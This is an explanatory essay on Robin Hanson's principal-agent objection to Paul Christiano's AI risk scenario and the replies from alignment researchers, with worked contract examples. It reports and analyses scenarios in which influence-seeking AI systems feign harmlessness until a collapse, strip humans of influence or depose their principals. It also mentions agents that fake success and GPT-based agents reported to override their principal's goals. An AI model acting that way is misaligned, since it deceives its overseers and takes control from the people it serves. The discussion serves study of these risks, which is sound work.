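# Hanson's Principal-Agent Objection to AI Risk and the Replies of Alignment Researchers

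## Hanson's objection and the economics behind it

In April 2019 the economist Robin Hanson argued that Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019), a widely read account of how AI could go badly, conflicts with what economists know about delegating work. Christiano works on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that try to do what people want. He had described people gradually losing control of their future to systems they had put to work. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) took this to mean that smarter agents will exploit their employers more, so much more that they ruin them. He knew of nothing in economics to support such a claim. Christiano replied that he was not predicting this, and other alignment researchers joined the discussion. Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed the economic research in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about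 AI risk?* to see what it could contribute.

### Principals, agents and rents

A principal delegates a task to an agent, who has interests or knowledge of its own. Shareholders and a chief executive are the textbook example, and a patient and a surgeon are another. Delegation becomes difficult when the principal cannot observe something the agent chooses, typically how hard to work. Economists call this hidden action. The principal sees only the result, which also depends on luck.

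Economists distinguish agency rents from agency losses. An agency rent is what the agent earns above the minimum needed to get it to do the task. An agency loss is the value the principal loses compared with delegating to an agent who is perfectly observed or shares its interests. Hanson calls the loss "agency failure", meaning getting less of what you want from your agent. The idea has since spread to computer science. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses "agency loss" for the gap between what a supervising AI agent intended and what the agents under it produce.

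An example shows where a rent comes from. A project pays the principal 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is 0.8 if the agent makes an effort, which costs it 10, and 0.4 if it does not. The agent has no better offer elsewhere, and neither side minds risk.

If the principal could see the effort, it would pay 10 for it and keep 80 − 10 = 70. If it can't see the effort, and also can't fine the agent for failure (a condition known as limited liability), it can only promise a bonus *b* for success. Effort raises the agent's chance of the bonus by 0.4, so the agent works only if 0.4 × *b* is at least 10, which requires a bonus of at least 25. With a bonus of 25, the agent expects 0.8 × 25 = 20 for work that costs it 10, and the difference of 10 is the rent. The principal nets 80 − 20 = 60, which is less than 70 but more than the 40 it would get by paying no bonus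 and letting the agent idle.

The rent depends on the ban on fines. Suppose the contract pays the agent 15 on success and fines it 10 on failure. With effort, the agent expects 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10, exactly the cost of working. Without effort, it expects 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 10 = 0. The gap between success and failure is still 25, so the incentive is as strong as before, but the agent earns no rent and the principal again expects 70.

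| Arrangement | Chance of success | Agent's expected pay | Rent | Principal's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort visible | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Effort hidden, no fines, bonus of 25 | 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Effort hidden, no bonus | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Effort hidden, fines allowed | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 70 |

With *p* for the chance of success with effort, *q* for the chance without it and *c* for the cost of effort, the rent under limited liability is *qc* / (*p* − *q*). The rent grows when success is weaker evidence that the agent worked. If *q* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the bonus has to be 50, which would leave the principal 40. The principal does better to pay nothing and let the agent idle, which brings in 60. The agent then earns no rent, but the principal is 10 short of the 70 it could have had with visible effort. The principal's loss can therefore exceed the agent's rent, and a low rent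 is not proof that delegation is going well.

The fines work this well only because the agent is indifferent to risk. A risk-averse agent would want extra pay to accept a contract that might lose it money, and the principal would bear that expense even though the agent ended up no better off.

### What Christiano described

Christiano wanted to replace the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise and quickly overpowers everyone else. His own two-part story assumes that AI is used fairly broadly across the economy and that nobody has solved the problem of making it try to do what its users intend.

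The first concerns measurement. Machine learning tries enormous numbers of strategies and keeps whatever scores well, which suits any goal that people can measure easily and soon. If I want Bob to vote for Alice, I can test different ways of persuading him, but I have no quick score for helping him work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants. Similarly, a fall in reported crime is easier to measure than crime prevented, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than control over resources. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal. A police force that optimises for fewer complaints will at first police better, but eventually it will hide its failures and suppress the complaints. Investors will own shares in ever more profitable companies while advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has an impact.

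For a while, people would notice some of this and repair the measures. But as the system grows more complicated, the repairs become too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand them over to trial and error too, with another measurable target to guide them. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and for part of the time people really would be getting richer. Christiano himself remarks that in the short term the forces taking control away from humans would not look so different from corporate lobbying or principal-agent problems in human institutions, so Hanson had some reason to draw on the principal-agent literature.

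The second part is about influence-seeking systems, which perform well because doing so gains them influence. Training rewards good performance whatever the motive, and their scores will look the same as those of systems with the goals their designers intended. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default, though he does not claim to know how often training would produce them. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, which suggests that such systems are common among the possible ones. On the other hand, training modifies systems step by step, and might settle on roughly the right goal before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

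Influence-seeking systems could be hard to get rid of. Rewarding systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best way to gain influence, and anyone policing them has to be able to out-think them. In Christiano's scenario, these systems therefore make themselves useful and look harmless for a long time. This changes once the world depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many systems failing together, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. The systems then have more to gain from holding influence after the collapse than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano also allows for a quieter version, in which military leaders one day find that their orders have no effect.

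### Hanson's case

Years earlier, Hanson had already debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a small and obscure AI might suddenly improve itself and take over the world within days, a scenario both men call "foom". Hanson replied that this contradicted the research on economic growth, in which innovation is mostly small, incremental and spread over many places. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he argues against Christiano in a similar way, using the research on agency instead of the research on growth.

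AIs that cost real resources must be paid, and if they earn more than humans, they could save and eventually own most capital. Hanson sets this worry aside as well known and not the one Christiano was raising, though Christiano would dispute this. Hanson sees the new element as the claim that, as AIs become more capable, they will extract so much more in rents, and people will lose so much more through agency failures, that people end up worse off than if the AIs had never improved.

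Hanson instead expects that if we do twice as much and get about twice as much value from it, we should also lose about twice as much to imperfect delegation, and our agents should earn about twice as much in rents. In the worked example, doubling every sum raises the rent from 10 to 20 and the principal's net from 60 to 120. If only the payoff doubles and the cost of effort stays the same, the rent stays at 10 and the principal nets 140. The principal gains in both cases. On Hanson's reading, Christiano's outcome would require losses to grow enough faster than output to cancel the entire gain. Hanson presents proportional growth only as something easy to believe, without deriving it from a model or citing any measurement. Examples like the one above also favor his view, because the worst thing the agent can do is to do nothing.

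Hanson next argues from what economists have found to make agency problems worse. The problems grow when agents can hide more of what they know and do, from rival agents as well as from the principal, and when information about outcomes is noisier or results depend less on effort. They also grow when either side is more impatient or averse to risk, when agents are harder to replace or can coordinate more easily, and when principals can threaten more extreme outcomes. "All else equal", he writes, the research has not found smarter agents to be more of a problem.

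Hanson's claim concerns intelligence with the other factors held fixed. A more capable AI may well be better at hiding what it does, and many copies of one system may find it easy to coordinate. Both factors are on Hanson's list. These possibilities don't refute his claim, but someone deciding whether to hand a task to a more capable AI cannot hold the other factors fixed, so the claim is less reassuring to that person than it first seems.

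Hanson's better argument draws on how economists build their models. They typically assume perfectly rational agents, who reason correctly in every possible situation, and Hanson points out that this amounts to assuming infinitely smart ones. If intelligence alone led agents to ruin their principals, that ruin should appear in these models. Instead, the agents usually earn limited and modest rents. The arithmetic above illustrates why. The agent calculates flawlessly and still gets only 10, because its gain depends on what the principal cannot see and on the ban on fines. The principal in the example also calculates flawlessly, however, and the two sides would later argue about models in which the principal does not.

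In the post's best-remembered passage, Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He asks whether the child is on average worse off for choosing a smarter adviser, or when all the available advisers become smarter. He finds this far from obvious. He finds it even less obvious that the child becomes maximally worse off as the advisers become maximally smart, and suspects the opposite. The case is well chosen because almost any competent adult can outwit a twelve-year-old, which answers the complaint that economists only study principals who are a match for their agents. But it is still an appeal to intuition, since Hanson gives no evidence of how young monarchs actually fared. Stuart Armstrong, one of those who replied, later brought up kings who were deposed by powerful subordinates.

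Hanson does not rule out that something special about the relation between humans and AI could vindicate Christiano. He says that the burden of argument lies with whoever claims this, because the principal-agent literature is large and robust, and notes that Google Scholar lists 234,000 papers under the keyword "principal-agent". It seems fair to ask for a mechanism. But the number is weaker evidence about intelligence than it looks, because it reflects how much economists have written about delegation, not how many of them varied the agent's intelligence. If few did, the absence of a finding is weak evidence, though it does mean that nobody could cite economics in Christiano's support.

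### The advice to wait

Hanson ends the post with the separate argument that even unusually severe agency problems with AI would not justify trying to solve them so far in advance of knowing the details. He says that in the year 1000 it would have been far too early to worry about cars, television or nuclear weapons.

He explained his reasoning more fully in September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that people will know more about the problem later, and will have more to spend on it if they save resources now, so starting early needs a special justification. Foom would justify it, since a sudden and unpredictable takeover leaves no chance to act afterwards, but Hanson thought people overestimated its probability. He said Christiano's story was at most a reason to expect bad consequences and gave no argument for starting far in advance. When his interviewers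 suggested that early work could at least build up a field of researchers, he asked what a field of nuclear conflict studies would have accomplished in the year 1000. He thought people should build a field shortly before they need it.

Hanson's advice to wait for concrete systems depends on how long the wait will be. In 2019 he believed that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several, partly because progress in computing had mostly come in many small steps and partly because earlier AI booms had also produced impressive demonstrations and then faded. That estimate is now dated. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that models complete software tasks that would take a human professional a full day. The legal scholar Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies principal-agent theory to AI agents that already work as personal assistants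 and virtual coworkers. For agents of this sort, the concrete systems Hanson advised waiting for already exist.

A commenter under Hanson's post pointed to some earlier evidence. In experiments from July 2023 by S. Phelps and R. Ranson, agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. This failure was far from catastrophic, but it is an agency problem that can be studied in detail, which Hanson had said was lacking.

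### What Hanson has said since

Hanson has returned to the subject several times and kept his core claim. In June 2022, he argued in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022) that people mostly help and harm one another through roles such as employer, landlord or soldier, and that the option to go elsewhere or the presence of rivals limits the harm. In his view, AIs that took over these roles would face AI competitors, and humans would have AI advisers. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them where passengers were waiting, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that ran a company or an army and stopped listening to its owners would be staging a coup, which he considers a danger people already know how to handle, and one owner's loss of control seldom threatens others. Where it does threaten them, as with cars or planes, he would rely on liability insurance.

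This is persuasive about failures that happen one at a time. But the catastrophe in Christiano's second part consists of many failures at once, against which competitors and insurers are of little use. Hanson dismisses as quite implausible Yudkowsky's idea that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into a single system. Even without a merger, though, many systems could fail together if they had similar weaknesses and met the same shock.

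The leaders of today's organisations already collect rents at the expense of owners and customers, and competition keeps these rents tolerable. Hanson (March 2023) concedes in *AI risk, again* that humans may find future AI-run ventures harder to control, because humans would be slower and less competent than those in charge, and culturally more distant from them. But he thinks that even rents two or four times as high would leave humans with a rich and growing future. He repeats his 2019 claim that the principal-agent literature does not show differences in smarts to be an issue, though he now adds the word "yet". The multiples are his judgement of what people could bear, and he does not estimate how high rents would actually go.

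He was blunter in an interview the same year, Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023). He said that economists have not found intelligence to be one of the parameters that worsen agency problems, and that he does not believe it is one. He argued that anyone hiring a butler or a driver would probably want a smart one, even though a smart one could in principle trick them better. In 2019 he had mainly reported that economists had no such finding. Here he adds his own belief that intelligence does not worsen agency problems, and supports it with everyday experience of hiring people, who work under laws and among other people of roughly their own ability.

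In the same interview, Hanson explained why he worries less than others about what AIs will want. He argued that people choosing a foreign country to retire to should care more about whether its residents obey the law than whether those residents share their values. He would likewise ask AIs to respect property and keep the peace.

Hanson does not appear to have restated or withdrawn the agency argument in 2025 or 2026. On his biography page, he describes his recent work as mostly about falling fertility and cultural drift, his term for a culture's slide into habits that no longer serve it. When he discusses AI in that work, he still trusts competition. In his undated post *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people will let capitalism govern the world of AIs more freely than they let it govern their own.

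## Replies from Christiano and Armstrong: lost influence and weak institutions

### Christiano's comments

In the comments under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Christiano replied that the outcome he described was not very different from one Hanson had set aside, in which AIs come to own most capital. In the first part of Christiano's essay, people end up unable to steer their society, and present human values are only one force among many by the time civilisation spreads through the stars. A world in which AIs own most capital could look much the same.

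Christiano thought that the principal-agent literature could help somewhat in estimating how much value people would lose to their AIs, but not in predicting what would happen afterwards. People who expect to live comfortably on their capital are relying on property rights, which he considered insecure. Property rights in space are especially weak, so humans would probably lose their influence over the stars if AIs greatly outcompeted them, even while human output rose. He had no strong view on how likely outright war was and did not think it mattered much to the scenario.

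Christiano also retold Hanson's story of the child king. In his retelling, the trouble starts when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. The competition between the kingdoms becomes too complex for the child to understand, so he has to defer more and more to his own advisers. Hanson found it odd that two competitors would both end up worse off when the pool of agents available to them improves, and asked for a concrete model.

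A simple model can produce this result. Suppose that each kingdom is worth 10 to its king. Deferring to a brilliant adviser costs a king 2 in lost control, and a king who defers while his neighbour does not can take land worth 5 from him. The child king's payoffs are then:

| | Neighbour keeps control | Neighbour defers |
|---|---|---|
| Child king keeps control | 10 | 5 |
| Child king defers | 13 | 8 |

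Each king does better by deferring, whatever the other does, so both defer and both get 8 instead of 10. The advisers earn no rent. The harm comes from rivalry between the principals, which a model with one principal and one agent leaves out. But the result depends on the numbers. If a brilliant adviser also raises his own kingdom's output by 3, both kings get 11, and better advisers leave them better off, as Hanson suspected. Christiano's version holds only if the lost control outweighs the extra output.

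### Absolute and relative loss

Carlier and Davidson later asked Christiano whether his scenario implied extremely high agency rents. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* quotes his reply that he did not think so. He sees the problem as rents making AI systems collectively better off, which gives humans a competitor where they used to be the only superpower. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Without conflict, humans lose only relative to AIs, or to other people who are better at using AI. He still counts this as a loss, because people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their short-term wealth.

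Suppose total wealth grows from 100 to 10,000 while the human share falls from 100% to 40%. Humans then own 4,000, forty times what they started with, but the AIs own 6,000.

Rents of ordinary size could be enough to produce the outcome Christiano describes. If AIs receive $15 of every $100 of income as rents and save all of it, while humans receive $85 and save $10, then AIs acquire 60% of all new wealth, leaving aside returns on earlier savings. So this outcome could follow even if Hanson is right that rents only grow in proportion to output.

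Christiano's account of lost influence requires AIs to keep what they earn. Hanson pointed out to Carlier and Davidson that most of what slaves earned above subsistence went to their owners, and that most of the wealth AIs generate could likewise go to the owners of capital. Christiano agreed that AIs would not become rich just by being superhuman and said they would need agency rents.

In the example, humans would have to lose more than 97.5% of their 4,000 to fall below the original 100. A war or a race for scarce resources might cause a loss that large, but people can lose most of their influence without a war. This probably explains why Christiano could say in 2019 that war hardly mattered to his scenario, and in 2020 that conflict is how people could end up worse off in absolute terms.

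Carlier and Davidson were not entirely sure why anyone should care about their share of influence rather than the total amount. Their best guess was that resources are finite and influence is zero-sum, so the share determines the amount. If there are 1,000 galaxies within reach, a 40% share is 400 of them, however rich everyone becomes.

Even the 4,000 may overstate the human position. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano described someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions to subordinates never seem to lead to anything, and who can't find out whom to hold accountable. He expected an alignment failure to look like this by default, because he did not expect people to push back very hard.

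### Which reading the essay supports

Hanson was not persuaded. He replied that the essay pretty clearly pointed to agency failures, since it described machines that give people what they measure instead of what they want, and that seem to help while quietly gaining influence. He said the fear of falling behind in relative wealth was very old, though Christiano had presented his worry as a new one. He also could not see how the principal-agent literature could fail to help with the consequences of agency failure, since he took that to be its purpose. He added that people have not bothered to define property rights in space because they can hardly use them yet, and that they will work harder on it once those rights become useful.

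The exchange about consequences looks partly like a misunderstanding. Economists study what a principal loses on the task it delegates, while Christiano was asking what the agents would later do with their earnings. Hanson's answer about space seems weaker because he assumes that humans will still be writing the rules when the rights become valuable, which Christiano doubts.

In September 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that Christiano's reply had left him "kind of baffled", because he had thought the agency problem was the whole point of the essay. He recalled Christiano denying that he had described an agency problem and saying he was worried about wealth redistribution. Hanson's recollection overstates the denial, since Christiano had accepted that people might lose value through agency failures. Hanson added that any large social change can redistribute wealth, and he did not see why AI would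 do so on a larger scale or more suddenly.

Both men can cite wording in *What failure looks like* to support their readings. Christiano wrote that proxies for what people care about "will come apart", that corporations would eventually profit mostly from manipulation, extortion and theft, and that people would be getting richer "for a while". That sounds like a world in which life gets worse. Carlier and Davidson mention some of these phrases in a footnote and conclude that, without further clarification, Hanson's reading was reasonable.

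Readers closer to Christiano had the same impression. In a later discussion of the essay, a commenter took its first part to describe people leading great lives with little control over the future. The commenter had explained this interpretation to about six others, all at least interested in AI safety, and none of them had read the essay that way.

However, Christiano's essay contrasts wealth on paper with effective control over resources, and its first part ends with people losing influence rather than becoming poor. When a commenter complained that the essay misled people about how violently things might end, Christiano admitted a miscommunication and explained that he had meant "influence" to include control of the military. The text seems to support Hanson's view of what life would be like along the way and Christiano's view of what people finally lose.

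Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that since the industrial revolution people have used more proxies and optimised them more heavily, and things have kept getting better. This is decent evidence against an absolute decline, though it comes from a period in which people could still notice a bad measure and replace it. It has little bearing on a relative loss of influence, because until now humans have not shared their influence with another species or with machines.

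### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues develop the lost-influence argument further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because these systems cannot run without people. Workers have received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. AI that replaces these people removes the pressure to look after them, even if no AI system ever seeks power. The closest existing parallel is a state that can neglect its citizens because it lives on oil revenue.

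Their relative disempowerment, in which humans stay wealthy but lose economic influence, is close to what Christiano described in 2020. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This suggests people could become worse off without a war. Even people who are forty times richer can afford less land than before if its price rises more than fortyfold. Hanson's trust in property rights also looks less safe under this argument, since AIs might come to do much of the work of drafting, interpreting and enforcing the law.

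Critics have questioned both whether this loss of influence would be bad and whether people would let it happen. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett noted that groups often lose relative power through economic growth. For example, the aristocracy lost relative power in the industrial revolution, and people generally do not regret it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in such scenarios only makes things worse, as if nobody would organise against it. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider resistance but expect competitors to displace those who resist. Still, their argument requires resistance to fail permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic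 way of getting it back. Delegating decisions does not meet this definition when people keep the power to change the rules, as they routinely do.

### Armstrong's deposed kings

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (May 2019), Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, gave historical examples of young monarchs who lost power. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lasted 36 days before his main administrator removed him. Armstrong also mentioned the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest, though he was 27 by then. Advisers have deposed many other adult rulers too.

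Armstrong argued that Hanson, by looking only at economics, considered only situations where strong institutions punish agents who go too far. In politics, institutions have often failed to do this, and agents have betrayed their principals completely when they could get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop AIs from abusing their power. Armstrong did not think people could count on this, but he said the question needed to be explored separately.

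In the earlier example of a project worth 100, the principal's return depends heavily on enforcement, even when the agent is equally clever in every case. One contract paid the agent 15 for success, fined it 10 for failure and left the principal with 70. If nobody can collect the fine, the agent expects 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 from working and 0.4 × 15 = 6 from idling, so it idles, and the principal nets 40 − 6 = 34. If the agent can also take the proceeds of a success, it works hard and expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and the principal gets nothing.

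Hanson replied that history contains many agency failures, some involving smart agents, but that a few examples hardly show that agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter. A commenter under Armstrong's post complained of selection bias, since a list of deposed children leaves out those whose regents served them faithfully. If advisers deposed child rulers about as often as adult ones, the commenter argued, that would be some evidence that the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser does not make things worse. Armstrong answered that he had used child rulers mainly because Hanson had, and that he meant their removal as an example of an agency problem economists rarely list.

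Hanson and the commenter are right about intelligence. Nobody in the discussion produced the rates, and they would be hard to interpret anyway, because a regent often has legal authority and command of the guards as well as greater wisdom. But Armstrong's conclusion was about enforcement, and a handful of cases is enough to show that catastrophic betrayal happens where nobody can prevent it.

Another commenter thought Christiano was concerned with whether at least one powerful AI would turn dangerous, so the average was the wrong thing to look at. If 1,000 systems each have an independent 0.1% chance of betraying their owners, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. How much that matters depends on how far the damage spreads.

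### Do economists assume enforcement?

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, had made a similar point in a comment on Hanson's post. He guessed that economists assume norms, laws and institutions that constrain both sides, which would explain why the principal's losses stay bounded. Hanson answered that the literature usually does not model norms and laws. A commenter pointed out that a model with no variable for courts may still be accurate only where courts work. The textbook *Contract Theory*, which Carlier and Davidson quote, explicitly takes as its benchmark a market economy in which a court perfectly enforces any contract that does not break existing laws.

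Hanson also said that plenty of the literature does not assume contracts are enforceable and accepts that norms matter. For example, *Incomplete Contracts*, a paper that applies ideas from law and economics to AI alignment, describes relational contracts, which private parties enforce through social sanctions or by ending a valuable relationship. Such a contract lasts as long as the agent has more to lose than to gain by breaking it. Suppose the relationship is worth 10 a year to the agent, starting next year, and the agent values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. The relationship is then worth 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90, so the agent will keep its word unless breaking it brings in more than 90.

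Carlier and Davidson doubt that this would restrain very powerful AIs. An AI that the police and the military can't constrain could get the work done by copying itself, coercing humans or dealing with other AIs, so it would have little to lose by breaking with a human principal.

Guive Assadi is more hopeful in AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He proposes giving AIs property rights so that they rely on the same property system as humans. If AIs then killed or robbed humans, they would undermine a system that is extremely valuable to them, partly because each AI might fear being next. In the example, his proposal would raise the 90. It would fail if AIs could agree to rob only humans and reliably keep to the rules among themselves.

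### Would people stop using AIs they could not control?

On contract enforceability, Carlier and Davidson take a position between Armstrong's and Hanson's. They agree that most of the literature assumes contracts can be enforced, and that this assumption is implausible where humans and their institutions are too weak to punish an AI, for example after a very fast jump in capabilities. They find it plausible while AIs are about as smart as humans, or if people use powerful AIs to enforce contracts. They also credit Garfinkel with the argument that if people could not enforce contracts with AIs, they would promptly realise this and stop using the AIs, so contracts are probably enforceable wherever people are using AIs.

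A commenter under the review found this last claim plausible but far from certain. The claim assumes that people can learn by trial and error, but they couldn't if an AI's abilities jumped suddenly or if it pretended to behave well until it was strong enough to stop. In the first part of Christiano's story, people are getting richer and may see no reason to stop using AIs. They might even know that they can't enforce their contracts but continue because the losses are small compared with the benefits. A rare shock or competition between users could still turn this into a catastrophe. The commenter accepted that trial and error gives some reason to expect enforceable contracts.

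Christiano gave two further reasons for doubt in his 2021 interview with AXRP. People who wanted to stop delegating to AIs might have no comparably efficient alternative, and they might notice the problem too late. He imagined a world with ten AI workers for every human, all of them bad employees, who might by then have seized the machinery people would use to replace them. Using AIs as enforcers does not obviously help either. Christiano had argued in *What failure looks like* that automated systems for suppressing influence-seeking would be under the same pressure to seek influence.

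These objections seem strong enough to refute the claim that people would "promptly" drop an AI that cheated them. People probably would if it cheated openly on a task they could check, but it is much less clear that they would drop a useful AI whose work was hard to check, especially if their competitors were using it.

In a separate reply to Armstrong, another commenter under the review treated the "contract" as a metaphor for the motivation that people give an AI when they build it, rather than as a legal document. On this view, the contract more or less enforces itself, because an AI has reason to protect its goals from change. The commenter saw two complications. An agent may agree to change its preferences as part of a bargain, and an AI whose program is too complicated for humans to understand may modify that program to make itself smarter.

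Carlier or Davidson answered that economists would represent an AI's motivation in its utility function, the description of what it wants, and would treat enforceability as a separate background assumption, but conceded that enforceability would not be an issue by default and that the review should have made this clearer. The commenter replied that people already delegate to computers by writing software, and that legal contracts would be unenforceable in the cases they were supposed to prevent.

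This answers Armstrong's objection only if people give the AI the motivation they intended, and Christiano's scenario assumes that they often fail. An influence-seeking system would protect the goals it actually has, so people would still need some outside way to restrain it.

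## Carlier and Davidson's review of the literature

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson published their review in February 2020, ten months after Hanson's post. They asked whether the principal-agent literature counts against Christiano's scenario or against the older accident scenario associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and with Yudkowsky, in which a very capable AI pursues its given goal in a catastrophic way its designers did not foresee. They also asked whether economists could extend their models to clarify either scenario.

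Carlier and Davidson searched the literature and talked to economists, including Daniel Garrett and Takuro Yamashita, whom they quote. They concluded in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that existing models provide little evidence for or against either scenario, because economists have mostly studied very different situations. But they thought new models could help estimate the rents AIs would earn.

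Much of this verdict rests on how rare certain models turned out to be, such as those in which the principal is the less capable party. A notice recommending the post to readers of the forum LessWrong praised the research but regretted that Carlier and Davidson had not described how they searched, so readers could not repeat the search or see where it might have missed something. The complaint is fair, although the economists Carlier and Davidson consulted had the same impression of the field. Garfinkel, who had discussed Hanson's critique on a podcast, later wrote that he was "pretty persuaded" by the review's conclusion, though he thought the question needed more work. He had also commented on the review, so he was not entirely independent.

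### Rents in Christiano's scenario

Carlier and Davidson find no conflict between Christiano's scenario and the literature, because Christiano told them that he did not expect unusually high rents. As they describe the scenario, AIs earn rents of ordinary size because their interests differ from people's and people monitor them imperfectly. The main harm comes later, when the AIs use what they have earned to gain influence or to fight humans. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an agent who buys a gun with her earnings and later shoots her principal, which is very bad for the principal but is not an agency rent.

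This seems right about the second part of Christiano's story, but less so about the first. A police force that hides its failures and an adviser who manipulates investors are doing the delegated job badly. These are agency losses even if the rents are modest, so the literature has some relevance to them.

The size of the rents still matters, since AIs that earn little are unlikely to become influential in this way. Carlier and Davidson mention several things that affect it, including the agent's private information and how accurately the principal can estimate what the agent produced. They quote an economics paper, *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents*, which says that complex and opaque tasks are harder to monitor and so leave the agent a larger rent. If AIs take on more such tasks, their rents should rise. In the earlier example, the rent would rise from 10 to about 17 if an idle agent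 succeeded 50% of the time instead of 40%.

Competition could push rents down. Copying an AI is much easier than training another worker, and a principal who auctions the job can choose the agent with the smallest incentive problem. If one applicant's effort cost 6 instead of 10, a bonus of 15 would be enough and the rent would be only 6. But copies of one system all have the same incentive problem, so copying alone may not reduce rents much. An auction between different systems looks more promising.

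It is also unclear what earning a rent would mean for an AI. A human can take a rent as higher wages or more free time, but an AI that its owner switches off after each task may have no way to save anything. Carlier and Davidson suggested studying historical cases of slaves who earned rents, since humans will own AIs at first.

### Wei Dai's correction

Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that agents will get some rents because interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, asked for a source. He expected agents to bid against each other until no rent was left. He had also found a lecture with a model in which both conditions hold but the agent earns no rent, because the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Carlier and Davidson agreed that their sentence was wrong and changed "will" to "could". They also dropped a claim that agents "inevitably"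 extract rents.

Wei Dai still did not see why imperfect monitoring should produce a rent if the agent had no other advantage, such as a lack of competitors. One reply said that a principal who could monitor perfectly would put a punishment for shirking in the contract. This explains why perfect monitoring removes rents, but not why imperfect monitoring creates them. Davidson distinguished agency rents, which competition between workers would eliminate, from monopoly rents, which competition between firms would eliminate. This left another commenter wondering whether the two were really the same thing.

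The missing condition is limited liability, which here means that the principal can't fine the agent for failure. In the earlier example, the principal can't see effort and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agent earns a rent of 10 under limited liability, but no rent if the principal can fine it.

Bidding does not remove this rent. A rival might offer to work for a bonus of 20, but the principal should not believe it, because effort would cost the rival 10 and raise its expected pay by only 8. Applicants could instead compete by paying for the job, but only if they have money. An agent that pays 10 up front and receives 25 on success ends up 15 ahead if the project succeeds and 10 behind if it fails, the same as under the contract with fines.

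So Wei Dai was right that imperfect monitoring does not create rents by itself. But the rent in the example is not a monopoly rent, because it persists however many identical applicants there are, as long as they cannot pay. Diverging goals do not create rents by themselves either. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that, in the idealised economic model, a principal with the same information as the agent can write a contract that makes the agent serve her even when their goals differ. Whether AIs would earn rents therefore depends partly on whether they have anything that people can take away.

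### Accidents and unawareness

The accident scenario fits the principal-agent framework better because the harm happens while the AI is carrying out its task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine asked to reverse ocean acidification. It develops a catalyst that works very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

The problem here is unawareness, a principal's failure to conceive of an action the agent can take. It differs from hidden action, where the principal knows the agent might shirk and designs the pay accordingly. In the vast majority of principal-agent models, the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson point out that such models exclude accidents caused by unawareness, so the models cannot be used to show that these accidents are unlikely.

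Garrett told them that a model with an unaware principal would be easy to write. Suppose the principal rewards a fall in carbon dioxide and thinks the only way to achieve it is to capture carbon. If there is also a chemical reaction that lowers carbon dioxide but indirectly kills everyone, she could end up paying the agent to kill everyone. Garrett thought economists may have given little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so immediate. He warned against concluding from the literature that they cannot happen.

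The same thing happens in the earlier example if the agent has a third option, faking success at a cost of 2. The principal then pays the bonus with probability 0.9, but the project yields nothing and the faking causes 200 of damage.

| Agent's choice | Agent's gain, bonus of 25 | Principal's net, bonus of 25 | Agent's gain, no bonus | Principal's net, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 60 | −10 | 80 |
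| Idle | 10 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Fake success | 20.5 | −222.5 | −2 | −200 |

A principal who does not know about faking offers a bonus of 25 and expects to net 60. But the agent gains more by faking than by working, so she ends up with a payoff of −222.5. A principal who knows about faking realizes that no bonus can make the agent prefer working, because faking takes less effort and is more likely to earn the bonus. Any bonus above 4 also makes the agent prefer faking to idling, so she does best to offer no bonus and keep the 40 that an idle agent brings in.

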